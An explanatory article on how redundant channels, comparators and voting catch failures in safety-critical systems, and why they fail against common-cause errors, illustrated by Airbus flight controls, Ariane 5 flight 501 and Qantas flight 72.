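# Redundant channels that share the same error: how comparators and voting work, and when they fail

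## How comparators, voting and third channels are meant to catch failures

Redundancy means giving a machine more than one way to do the same job, so that it can survive the failure of a single part. Engineers rely on it where a wrong output can kill people, such as in aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, spacecraft and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. In one common arrangement, two or more computers calculate the same quantity separately, another device compares their results, and the machine acts on a result only if another result agrees with it. Developers of automated cars and of software built on language models have adopted the same idea.

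Comparing the outputs of redundant computers is a good way to catch a fault in one of them, but a poor way to catch an error that several share, because the check only measures agreement and computers that are wrong in the same way agree. In a vote, they can even outvote the only computer that is right. How much redundancy protects a system therefore depends on what the redundant parts have in common, which is often hard to find out before something goes wrong.

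### One channel, two channels, three

A channel is one complete path from input to output, such as a sensor with its computer and program, that another path can replace. A machine with only one channel has little to check that channel against. The computer can test its own memory and confirm that its program steps run in the right order, but a program that runs exactly as written will still output a wrong value if its formula is wrong or its sensor has failed.

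In a two-channel system, both channels take in the command or sensor reading and compute an output. A comparator, which is a device or program that checks whether two outputs agree within a set tolerance, then subtracts one output from the other. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, at least one channel is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Navigators of sailing ships had the same problem with chronometers, the precise clocks they used to work out longitude, and an old rule was to take one or three, never two. Two channels are enough, however, for a machine that can simply stop when they disagree, because there is no need to identify the faulty one.

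A machine that must keep running when two channels disagree needs a way to decide which to trust. Third-channel arbitration uses a third source to decide, either by vote or by switching. In the usual vote, called two-out-of-three, the machine accepts the value on which at least two of three channels agree. This is a simple count for yes-or-no outputs, but measured quantities need more care because three working sensors seldom give exactly the same figure. *A Fault Integrator Based Vote&Monitor Design for Gracefull Degradation* (Arslan, Tugrul and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for aircraft signals. The voter drops any signal whose built-in test reports a fault. It then takes the median, or middle value, of the remaining signals, excludes any signal that stays far from the median for a prolonged time, and passes on the mean of the rest. For example, if three airspeed readings are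 250, 252 and 180 knots, the median is 250. If the reading of 180 persists, the voter excludes it and sends the flight controls 251, the mean of the other two.

That procedure doesn't test which reading is true. If the probes that read 250 and 252 have the same blockage, and the aircraft is flying at 180 knots, the voter follows the same steps and excludes the good probe.

Arbitration by switching needs other evidence to pick the channel, and that evidence can be of a different kind from the channels in dispute. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes a check of this sort on Airbus airliners, used when only one inertial unit (a box that measures the aircraft's motion) is left to supply the rate at which the nose is rising or falling. The computers use that rate to estimate the load factor (the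 g-force on the aircraft) and compare the estimate with measurements from separate accelerometers. An accelerometer of another design is much less likely to share the inertial unit's fault than a second copy of the unit would be, so its agreement is stronger evidence that the unit is working.

The checking equipment can fail too. Arslan and colleagues found three logic errors in the voter in their first round of tests, which covered 62 percent of the algorithm. Briere and colleagues describe how a monitoring channel can also stop working without any outward sign, so that nobody finds out until the channel it should be checking fails as well. To catch this, each Airbus computer tests itself whenever the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day.

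### Tolerance and persistence time

The Airbus A310, an airliner of the early 1980s, uses a comparator in the computers that control its slats and flaps, the panels that pilots extend from the front and back edges of the wing for take-off and landing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two different programs running on two different microprocessors, each with its own timing. The comparator checks their outputs continuously, and if they differ by more than a defined threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay.

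That comparator has two settings. The tolerance is the largest difference it ignores, and the persistence time is how long a larger difference must last before the comparator acts.

The comparator needs a tolerance because healthy channels do not match exactly. Briere and colleagues list the ordinary causes: sensors are slightly inaccurate, mechanical linkages have some slack, and the two computers sample their inputs at different instants. Arithmetic alone can also cause differences. Knight and Leveson report that in an earlier programming experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, programs that performed the same calculation in a different order gave slightly different answers, which looked like failures. The persistence time allows for large but brief differences, such as those that occur when a pilot has just moved a lever and only one computer has registered the new position.

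A hypothetical flap comparator with a tolerance of 2 degrees and a persistence time of half a second illustrates the trade-off.

- A channel that settles 1.5 degrees away from the correct angle passes for the rest of the flight.
- A channel that jumps by 20 degrees for three tenths of a second also passes. If the timer starts again from zero each time the outputs come back together, the channel can repeat the jump indefinitely.
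- A channel that jumps by 20 degrees and stays there trips the comparator, but only after half a second in which the wrong command may already have moved the flap.

Tightening both settings would catch all of these sooner, but it would also disconnect healthy computers because of sensor scatter and timing differences. Each false alarm leaves the aircraft without equipment it may need later in the flight.

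Airbus's engineers say the comparator's settings have to be "wide" enough to avoid unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate any errors that go undetected. To find out what it can tolerate, they assess how each error within the signal and timing thresholds would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure. The right tolerance for a comparator therefore depends at least as much on the strength and handling of the aircraft as on the quality of the computers. Arslan and colleagues likewise say that the soundness of their voter depends on thresholds that engineers derive for the particular application.

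Both settings apply to the difference between the channels' outputs. If two channels make the same error, that difference is zero, so a comparator can't detect the error however tight its tolerance.

### Stopping safely and carrying on

A fail-safe system stops or disconnects safely after a fault. The A310's slat and flap system qualifies because, as Knight and Leveson note, backup procedures allow the aircraft to keep flying and land safely without it. Briere and colleagues add that losing the system adds a manageable amount to the crew's workload. The designers feared a runaway, in which a surface moves without a command. The system therefore disconnects on any lasting disagreement between channels, since losing the slats and flaps is inconvenient but a runaway is dangerous.

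The railway around Gothenburg in Sweden made a similar trade-off. Knight and Leveson report that the Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs there to set points (the movable rails that direct trains between tracks), control the signals and manage traffic. If the two programs gave different results, the signal lights went to red. Andersson and Hagelin give the manufacturer's account in *Computer Controlled Interlocking System*. LM Ericsson worked with the railways on a fail-safe interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. According to Rail UK's *Gothenburg Central's five-year signalling upgrade complete*, the interlocking installed at the station in 1978 was the world's first to run on a computer; a newer system has since replaced it. An unnecessary red light delays a train by some minutes, but the comparison gives no protection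 when both programs wrongly turn a signal green.

An aircraft whose controls are entirely electrical has no equivalent of the red light, because once it is in the air there is no safe state to fall back on. Sommerville (2004) gives this as the reason fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, has to tolerate faults. The system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

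Airbus built a fail-operational system out of fail-safe parts. Each flight-control computer on the A320, which entered service in 1988, contains a control channel that drives the surface and a monitor channel that checks it. If they disagree for long enough, that computer cuts its own outputs and another takes over. The system does not need to identify which channel is wrong, because it stops using both. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the order of takeover on a later model, the A340-600. One primary computer normally controls pitch, the up-and-down attitude of the nose. If it fails, control passes to a second primary computer, then to each of two secondary computers in turn. One of the four is enough to control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety target, and the fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one computer already broken.

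Airbus aircraft also fall back in steps when sensors fail. Their normal control laws, the formulas that turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, require at least two independent sources of information that agree. When failures leave nothing to compare, the computers switch to a direct law, in which each surface moves in proportion to the stick. The pilot loses the automatic protections against stalling and overspeed, but the aircraft still flies much like a conventional one.

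A standby unit is a computer that takes over when the active one fails, and people easily confuse it with a channel under comparison. A comparator continuously checks the first channel against the second. A standby unit plays no part in detection and comes into use only after something else, such as a monitor or a self-test, has declared the active unit faulty. An active unit and a standby without a comparator will therefore survive one unit going dead, but will transmit a wrong value from a unit that seems to be working. If the standby is an identical copy, it also has the same defect that stopped the first unit.

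That second weakness has shown up in service. On one A320 flight the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both computers that control the elevators and ailerons shut down. Traverse and colleagues trace the loss to a batch of these computers containing a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. The A320 also carries three computers of another type, and the engineers cite the episode as evidence of the benefit of having two types. They also cite an A340 flight on which a peculiar failure of one component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers.

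Mixing types in this way is called design diversity, which means building channels with different teams, methods, sensors or hardware so that they do not fail together. On the A320, one manufacturer built the elevator and aileron computers around a Motorola-type 68010 processor, while other companies built the spoiler and elevator computers around an 80186. The control and monitor channels of each type run different software, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one could perform the same functions. Diversity can be lost unintentionally. As fewer companies make electronic components, two design teams that choose their parts independently become more likely to choose some of the same ones. Traverse and colleagues say that Airbus now has its teams agree in advance to pick different parts.

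### What independence is worth

The case for redundancy is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose each of two channels gives a wrong output on 1 occasion in 10,000. If a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the other, both are wrong on only 1 occasion in 100 million. For programs, Knight and Leveson state the general rule that, to a first approximation, the failure probability of a system with N independent versions falls as the Nth power of the failure probability of one version.

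Even on this favourable assumption, the designs involve different trade-offs. A fail-safe pair stops whenever either channel is wrong, which happens about 2 times in 10,000, twice as often as a single channel fails, but it almost never acts on a wrong value. Two-out-of-three voting goes wrong when at least two channels do, which happens about 3 times in 100 million because there are three possible pairs. Voting is slightly more exposed to double failures than the fail-safe pair, but far better at keeping the machine running. These figures for wrong outputs are on the pessimistic side, because two channels that fail for unrelated reasons will often give different wrong answers, which a comparator can still catch.

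Common-cause failure, the failure of several channels from one cause, changes the sum completely. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a conference paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts such failures at typically one tenth of the total. The standard way to include them is the beta-factor model, in which the Greek letter β stands for the fraction of a channel's failures that strike all the channels together. If *p* is the probability that one channel is wrong, then

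P(both wrong) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two unrelated failures coincide. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and β at one tenth, the shared term is 1 in 100,000. The coincidence term is about 8 in a billion, less than a thousandth of the shared term. If the shared failures also give matching outputs, the pair passes a wrong value about once in 100,000 occasions, instead of the once in 100 million expected if the channels failed independently.

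| Arrangement | Channels fail independently | One tenth of failures are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, wrong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, both wrong | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Three channels, at least two wrong | about 3 in 100 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Three channels, all wrong | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a third identical channel, or even a tenth, hardly changes the values in the right-hand column. The total gain over a single channel is a factor of ten, which is 1/β. Jones concludes that more than two or three identical units usually add little reliability when common causes are significant.

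Aviation rules require that any combination of failures with catastrophic results be "extremely improbable", which Traverse and colleagues translate as one in a billion per flight hour. Two independent channels would reach that figure if each failed about 3 times in 100,000 hours. If the channels shared a tenth of their failures, each could fail no more than once in 100 million hours, and with channels that reliable, the second would be much less needed.

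The figure of one tenth is typical across many kinds of equipment, but the data behind such values are thin. Hark, Britton and colleagues complain in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that failure databases sometimes do not separate independent failures from common ones. Analysts at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimate the common-cause failures of rockets from records of nuclear power plants because they have nothing more suitable. The argument does not depend on the exact figure, though. If only 1 failure in 100 were shared, two channels would still both be wrong about once in a million occasions, a hundred times more often than independence predicts. In this example, shared failures stop dominating only when fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures are shared, and nobody could establish so low a fraction from the records that Hark and colleagues describe.

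For software, the figure may be far too optimistic. Identical programs given identical inputs make identical mistakes, so for a programming error in duplicated software, β is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection. In Airbus's safety analysis, Briere and colleagues assign probabilities to physical hardware faults but assess design faults only qualitatively.

Common-cause failures also differ in which defenses work against them. Jones (2012), in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, separates common-event failures, in which a single outside event such as a fire hits several units, from common-mode failures, in which units fail in the same way for the same reason, perhaps at different times. A spare stored elsewhere can replace a unit lost to a fire in the equipment bay, but it doesn't help against a design defect because it has the same defect. Jones (2016) accordingly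 uses a working definition of a common-cause failure as one that identical redundant systems or spare parts cannot fix.

Physical separation protects against many of the events that can affect several channels at once. Airbus puts the flight-control computers in three different places and runs some of the links to the control surfaces under the floor, others overhead and others through the cargo compartment. Separation does not protect against an error in a formula that all the computers contain. This kind of common-mode error matters most for a comparator, because several channels produce the same wrong output and the comparator detects no disagreement.

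### Agreement that proves less than it seems to

People who run redundant machines tend to treat agreement as confirmation, and they are often right to. The danger is an illusory shared belief, which looks confirmed because several channels or people seem to hold it, but which rests on one source or is not actually shared. A computer's "belief" here is just the value it has stored and is acting on.

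The more common form is agreement that rests on one source. Two computers that read the same broken sensor will agree, and so may two programs that different teams wrote from the same mistaken specification. Treating such agreement as independent confirmation is a mistake. Knight and Leveson found the same mistake in a method some engineers had proposed for testing safety-critical software. The engineers would write two versions, run both on a very large number of cases, and accept an output as correct whenever the versions matched, which would save them from working out the right answers by hand. Researchers had used this method in two earlier experiments, so they could have missed any error that both versions made. Knight and Leveson instead checked their 27 programs against a separately tested one, and found that the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have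 if their failures were independent.

In the other form, the channels hold different values, but each operates as if they all held the same one. One cause is a Byzantine fault, which makes a component appear different to different observers. For example, a weak electrical pulse may register as a 1 in one computer and as a 0 in another. Healthy computers can then compute different outputs, each correct for the data it received, and a vote may disconnect a healthy one.

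The two forms call for different remedies. If several channels depend on one sensor or specification, exchanging data only makes them agree more, so the missing evidence has to come from an instrument or method that does not share that source. When channels wrongly take their data to be the same, the first step is for each computer to pass on what it received, so that the others can find the discrepancy before they act on it.

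## An identical backup that failed first: Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996 because the same design error shut down a navigation computer and its identical standby. The rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana and flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved and blew up about 4 kilometres above the ground. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about 370 million US dollars) and a year's delay to the programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an Inquiry Board chaired by Lions, which reported within seven weeks. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to software that had no purpose after lift-off.

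### Two units running one program

Ariane 5 measured its motion with an inertial reference unit, a box containing laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that worked out the rocket's velocity and attitude (the direction it pointed). The unit sent these figures to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles.

The rocket carried two such units with the same hardware and software. One was active, and the other was in "hot" standby, running and calculating all the time. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby immediately, provided the standby was working. The Lions report describes no comparison between the two units' measurements.

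The times below count from H0, the moment of the command to ignite the main engine. Lift-off came about 7 seconds later.

| Time from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | Both units enter flight mode, and the alignment program begins a 50-second run |
| 36.7 s | A number overflows in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 s | The same number overflows in the active unit, which also shuts down |
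| moments later | The nozzles swing to their limits and the rocket veers |
| about 39 s | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 s | The alignment program would have stopped |

The number was the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. At 36.7 seconds the value in the standby unit was too large to convert, so the processor raised an exception, the signal that it can't complete an instruction. As its specification required, the unit then reported a failure, stored the details in memory and stopped its processor. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

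The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit was sending diagnostic bits, which the main computer processed as flight data showing a large deviation in attitude that had not happened. To correct it, the main computer swung the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's nozzle, as far as they would go. This turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the central stage.

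The order in which the units failed made almost no difference. If the active unit had overflowed first, the standby could have steered the rocket for about a twentieth of a second.

The telemetry was also designed for only one unit to fail. It could transmit failure details from whichever unit stopped first, but not from the second. Investigators therefore had to recover the active unit, whose memory helped them establish the sequence of events. They then ran the unit's software on the ground with the actual flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

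### Why the program was running, and why nobody had protected the number

Before launch, an inertial unit has to find the vertical and true north. The alignment program that does this assumes the rocket is standing still at a known place. Once the rocket moves, the program treats the motion as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

Ariane 4's engineers had a reason to keep the alignment running. On that rocket, the units entered flight mode 9 seconds before H0, and 5 seconds before H0 other equipment began operations that took hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two points, the ground equipment needed up to 50 seconds to regain full control. Keeping the alignment running for those 50 seconds let the launch team restart the countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more, so they could still use a short launch window. The feature proved useful once,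 on flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets' units would share software. Lions presumes they thought it unwise to change a program that worked well on Ariane 4. On flight 501, the overflow happened about ten seconds before the alignment program would have stopped by itself.

The decision to leave out the protection also dated from Ariane 4. The engineers wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 percent of its capacity, and every extra check used some of that capacity. They examined the operations that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

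The assumption that the horizontal bias would stay within its limit was correct for Ariane 4, which does not gain enough horizontal velocity in its first 40 seconds to exceed it. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so an engineer working from it did not have the figures that would have shown there was no longer a safety margin. The code also contained no explanation for leaving the three variables unprotected.

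Ariane 4's good record was therefore weak evidence that the software would work on Ariane 5. Its successful flights had tested the conversion only at Ariane 4's speeds, and more of them would not have tested it at Ariane 5's higher speeds.

### A sound response to a different kind of fault

Shutting down after an exception is reasonable if the cause is a random hardware fault. If a memory chip fails in the active unit, for example, the standby's chips are very unlikely to fail in the same second. The faulty unit could not be restarted in flight, because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown, so the obvious choice was to stop it and switch to its copy.

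Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to an identical standby does not protect against a design fault. The standby ran the same program and sensed the same motion, so it reached the same overflow. The error itself was harmless, but the shutdown rule made it fatal by switching off two units that, as Lions points out, were still healthy. The number that overflowed had no use in flight, so if the program had discarded it and continued, the attitude data would presumably have stayed good.

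The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures and presuming that software was correct. It argued that engineers should instead presume software faulty until it was shown to be correct.

Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, generalized the problem. If failed units go silent, a system of *n* units can survive *f* failures with *n* = *f* + 1. If they can send wrong values, as the active unit did when it sent diagnostic bits, a vote needs *n* > 2*f*, or three units to survive one failure. Neither number is enough if one fault can make all *n* units fail, so the designer must either prove that the shared design contains no such fault or build the units differently. Ariane's designers did neither, and Le Lann accepts that more copies of the same unit would not have saved the flight.

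He also suggests that a majority vote in the main computer would have made up for the missing check on the horizontal bias. That is hard to reconcile with his own argument, because when identical units have all shut down, there is no correct value for a vote to select.

### What a comparator would have shown

The Board did not consider a comparator between the two inertial units, but its timings are precise enough to estimate what one would have done. For the first 36.7 seconds it would have correctly shown agreement, because both units were measuring the rocket's motion well. Even a comparator that read the horizontal bias directly would have shown two nearly equal values rising together. Comparing either value with 32,767, the largest number a 16-bit signed integer can hold, would have detected the overflow.

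When the standby stopped, the comparator would have registered a disagreement for 0.05 seconds, less than one data cycle. By then both units had failed. If their diagnostic patterns happened to match, the comparator would have gone back to reporting agreement. If they differed, it would have reported a fault that both units had already reported. The difficulty on this flight was responding to the fault, not detecting it, because a rocket in the air can't disconnect its guidance.

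Le Lann thinks the main computer should have handled error messages separately from flight data, but concedes that this would not have prevented the loss. The computer would have recognised the diagnostic bits and avoided one disastrous command, but it would still have had no attitude data, which it needed from a source that did not run the same program.

A later Ariane 5 flight, VA241 on 25 January 2018, is a better example of an error that a comparator misses. The inertial units need an azimuth, or compass direction, to align themselves. Most missions to geostationary transfer orbit use 90 degrees, but this one required 70. Arianespace (2018), the company that operated the rocket, attributed the error to a wrong value in the specifications for both units, which sent the rocket 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds of flight. According to Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of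 Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018), the rocket left its two satellites in an orbit tilted 20.6 degrees to the equator instead of the planned 3. Neither unit had failed and the two presumably agreed closely throughout, so only a check against the mission's intended path could have exposed the mistake.

### The recommendations

The Board made fourteen recommendations. The most direct was to switch off the alignment program at lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that isn't needed. The Board also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, that an exception stop only the task that raised it where feasible, and that engineers take software failures into account when deciding which components are critical.

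For testing, the Lions report recommended including trajectory data in the specifications and running complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended that project teams identify the assumptions in their code about the size of each quantity and bring in reviewers from outside the project.

ESA promised to act on all of it. Its commitments in *Ariane 501* (1996) include disabling alignment after lift-off, no longer shutting down the processor when a fault is detected, simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics, and reviewing how the rocket handles double failures.

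Under the rule about best available data, a unit with a real hardware fault may keep sending wrong values where it would once have gone silent, so the main computer needs some way to detect them. The rule is still an improvement for a rocket that cannot fly without attitude data, but it makes checks on that data more important.

None of the fourteen recommendations called for a second inertial unit of a different design, and ESA said the report did not implicate the system's architecture. The fixes removed this fault and made others easier to find on the ground, but any design error that the new tests missed would still be in both units.

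### Code, requirements, reuse or testing

The Board formally concluded that specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software caused the loss of guidance. Others disagreed almost immediately. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected explanations from fellow researchers, who variously blamed programming, design, requirements, testing and management. He thought all of them were valid and added risk management, because the engineers' decision to leave the variable unprotected was correct when they made it, but nobody reviewed it when the rocket changed.

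In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blame the way the module was reused. They think the original programmers were entitled not to check for the overflow, having shown that it could not happen on Ariane 4. But they find it unacceptable that the reused module carried no precise statement of its limits. They would have had the programmer write the maximum horizontal bias into the code as a precondition, a condition that must hold before the routine runs. Reviewers would then have checked every use of the module against it, and Jézéquel and Meyer think this would probably have prevented the crash.

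Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that a written precondition would have caught the error. Engineers who considered the overflow practically impossible might never have written one. Even if they had, reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had left out, to see that the rocket would violate it. This is a strong objection, because reviewers can't check a precondition without the flight values to compare with it. Garlington has more confidence in an integrated test, which would have exposed the fault even without reviews or code changes.

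The project had originally planned a test of that kind, in which the real inertial units, fed with simulated signals, would be connected to full simulations of the flight. In 1992 the engineers replaced the units with software models. According to Lions, they did so because the units had supposedly been fully qualified already, the test electronics could not reproduce the sensors' precision, and only a model could simulate failures. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on separate qualification or on the record of Ariane 4. A model also has a more basic weakness as a test of this fault, because it reproduces the behaviour its programmers know about, and nobody knew about the overflow.

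Ladkin (1998), who weighed the arguments of Jézéquel and Meyer against Garlington's, classed the accident as a requirements error. The program met the Ariane 4 requirements, and nobody carried its range limit into the Ariane 5 requirements. He still partly blamed the programming language, because a language that required programmers to write "no handler" explicitly would have drawn the safety examiners' attention to the gap.

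Le Lann went further and denied that the failure was a software problem. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he argues that only an engineer who knew the whole rocket could have known that alignment was useless after lift-off. He notes that flights 502 and 503 succeeded with the alignment program inhibited, so correcting its code played no part in their success. Ladkin's research group, RVS, later called this argument compelling in *The Ariane 5 Failure*. The two flights show that stopping the program was enough to avoid this failure, but a protected conversion or a realistic ground test would probably have saved flight 501 too.

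Which of these explanations is best matters less for redundancy, because both units shared the code, the requirements, the reused module and the test programme, so a mistake in any of them would affect both. Le Lann lists questions that someone should have asked about the design, including whether the two units might fail together, despite the assumption that they would not. He thinks that software engineers working on one unit were unlikely to ask this, and that it was the job of the people who designed the whole system.

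## One faulty sensor unit that passed every check: Qantas flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots because its flight-control computers accepted false readings from one of its three sensor units. The plane, Qantas flight 72, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously.

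The A330's computers acted on false readings from one sensor unit even though they received correct readings from the other two throughout the flight. Ariane 5's main computer, by contrast, had no good attitude data left after both of its inertial units shut down.

### Three sensor units and three computers

The false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when this angle exceeds a critical value, and lowering the nose corrects the stall. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2 to 3 degrees. If its computers calculate a much higher angle, they automatically push the nose down.

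Three small vanes on the forward fuselage, one on the left and two on the right, measure the angle of attack. Each vane feeds its own air data inertial reference unit (air data unit for short), which also works out airspeed, altitude and the aircraft's motion. All three units send their readings to each of three primary flight-control computers. One computer, normally number 1, acts as master and calculates how far each control surface should move. The others can take over if it fails.

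Each primary computer has two lanes. The command lane calculates the orders and drives the control surfaces, and the monitor lane repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the two disagree for long enough, another computer takes over the task, as on the A320. The lanes have separate processors, memories and power supplies, and different teams wrote their software.

### How the computers filtered the readings

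For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three units' values. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because two of the three vanes are on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft slips sideways, those two can both misread in the same way, and the median would then be wrong even if the left vane was correct. The computers therefore averaged units 1 and 2, one from each side, and used unit 3 as a check.

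The ATSB describes the procedure, which in simplified form had five steps:

1. Compare each of the three values with their median, 25 times a second.
2. If they are close, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast that average can change.
3. If unit 1 or unit 2 is further from the median than a set threshold, stop using the current values and hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
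4. If any unit stays beyond its threshold for more than 1 second, reject its air data for the rest of the flight. If that unit is 1 or 2, put unit 3 in its place after the hold.
5. If no unit has been rejected when the hold ends, accept the average of the current values from units 1 and 2 once, without the rate limit or the comparison with the median. Then return to normal operation.

This dealt with most faults. A reading that jumped and stayed wrong led to rejection after one second, and one that drifted had only a small effect before it crossed the threshold. Short spikes had no effect if they ended before the hold did.

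The weakness was in step 5, which worked only if a disturbance too short for rejection was over after 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present at that moment, the computers included it in the average. They also didn't reject the unit, because neither spike lasted a full second.

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

| Time from start of first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
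|---|---|---|---|
| Before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | first spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Before 1 s | back to normal | about 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | second spike, 50.6° | about 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | back to normal | about 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

The 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3, rounded down. It triggered two automatic corrections at once. Stall protection moved the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose) by 4 degrees, and a correction for the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. The rate limit, meant to soften sudden changes, then prolonged the error by slowing the return to the correct value. The captain's stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

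A larger false reading would have done less harm, because the computers switch off stall protection when the angle of attack they use exceeds 30 degrees. A spike above about 58 degrees would have reduced the elevator movement from 10 degrees to 6.

### The flight

Unit 1 began sending false values at 12:40:26 local time. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew started to receive brief, contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The captain flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady. Switching off unit 1's air data was the only action that would have prevented what followed, but the crew received no message to do so.

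At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The vertical acceleration near the aircraft's centre of gravity reached −0.80 g, compared with 1 g in normal flight. People float at 0 g, so at −0.80 g anyone who had hit the ceiling was pressed against it with a force of about four-fifths of their weight. At least 60 seated passengers had their belts unfastened. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds before the captain began to regain height.

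The second pitch-down came at 12:45:08 and was milder, reaching 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed at 13:32.

### Why the monitor lane did not stop the command

The command and monitor lanes received the same three angle readings and ran the same algorithm. Separate teams had written the two programs, but both had worked from the same flawed specification. When the hold ended, both lanes therefore calculated an angle of about 26 degrees and commanded the nose down.

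The comparison between the lanes did trip during the first pitch-down, but only because of timing. The lanes' clocks are deliberately unsynchronised, so the lanes sample the sensors at slightly different instants. One lane came out of its hold slightly before the other and began its gradual return from 26 degrees slightly earlier. The elevator positions they calculated therefore differed for long enough to register as a fault, but the elevators were already moving by then.

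Computer 1 then stopped controlling the elevators, as designed. Computer 3 became master but tripped within seconds for a similar reason, so computer 2 took over and was the master when the second pitch-down began. Each time, the comparators had replaced one working computer with another that ran the same algorithm on the same readings.

The comparators eventually limited the damage, although they still hadn't identified the faulty unit. After more comparator trips during the second pitch-down, control went back to computer 1, which could now work only in a reduced mode without stall protection. The ATSB cites this as a reason the aircraft was unlikely to suffer many pitch-downs as severe as the first.

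The computers had enough data to reject the spike, because units 2 and 3 agreed on a normal angle. The median would therefore have been correct at the moment step 5 ignored it. The ATSB also lists checks that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect: a rate limit on each unit's reading before averaging, a range check, and a comparison of the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. An A330 normally operates at an angle of attack between 1 and 10 degrees, and an airliner in smooth cruise does not go from 2 to 50 degrees in a fraction of a second.

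Unit 1 had its own range check, but the check came before the stage of processing where the error arose. It would probably have missed the spike anyway, because the unit's permitted output ran from −40 to +90 degrees.

### A fix for two wrong sensors

Airbus introduced the 1.2-second hold while correcting a different problem. The A330 and A340 first used the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two vanes on the right were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, the only correct one. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

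The engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring. They therefore required the computers to take a fresh reading before starting another hold (step 5).

The redesign shows how hard it is to protect against both one wrong reading and two. Averaging the left and right sides gives the right-hand pair less influence than a median would, but it also lets each averaged unit affect the result directly whenever the other checks are off. Airbus could have avoided this flaw by keeping the average and still comparing the fresh reading with the median.

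In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen the result, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. But it identified only one cause, two units sending wrong angles at the same time, and put the chance of that below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the investigators that it had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had never seen more than a few on any one flight. The failure analysis by the air data unit's manufacturer did not mention repeated spikes.

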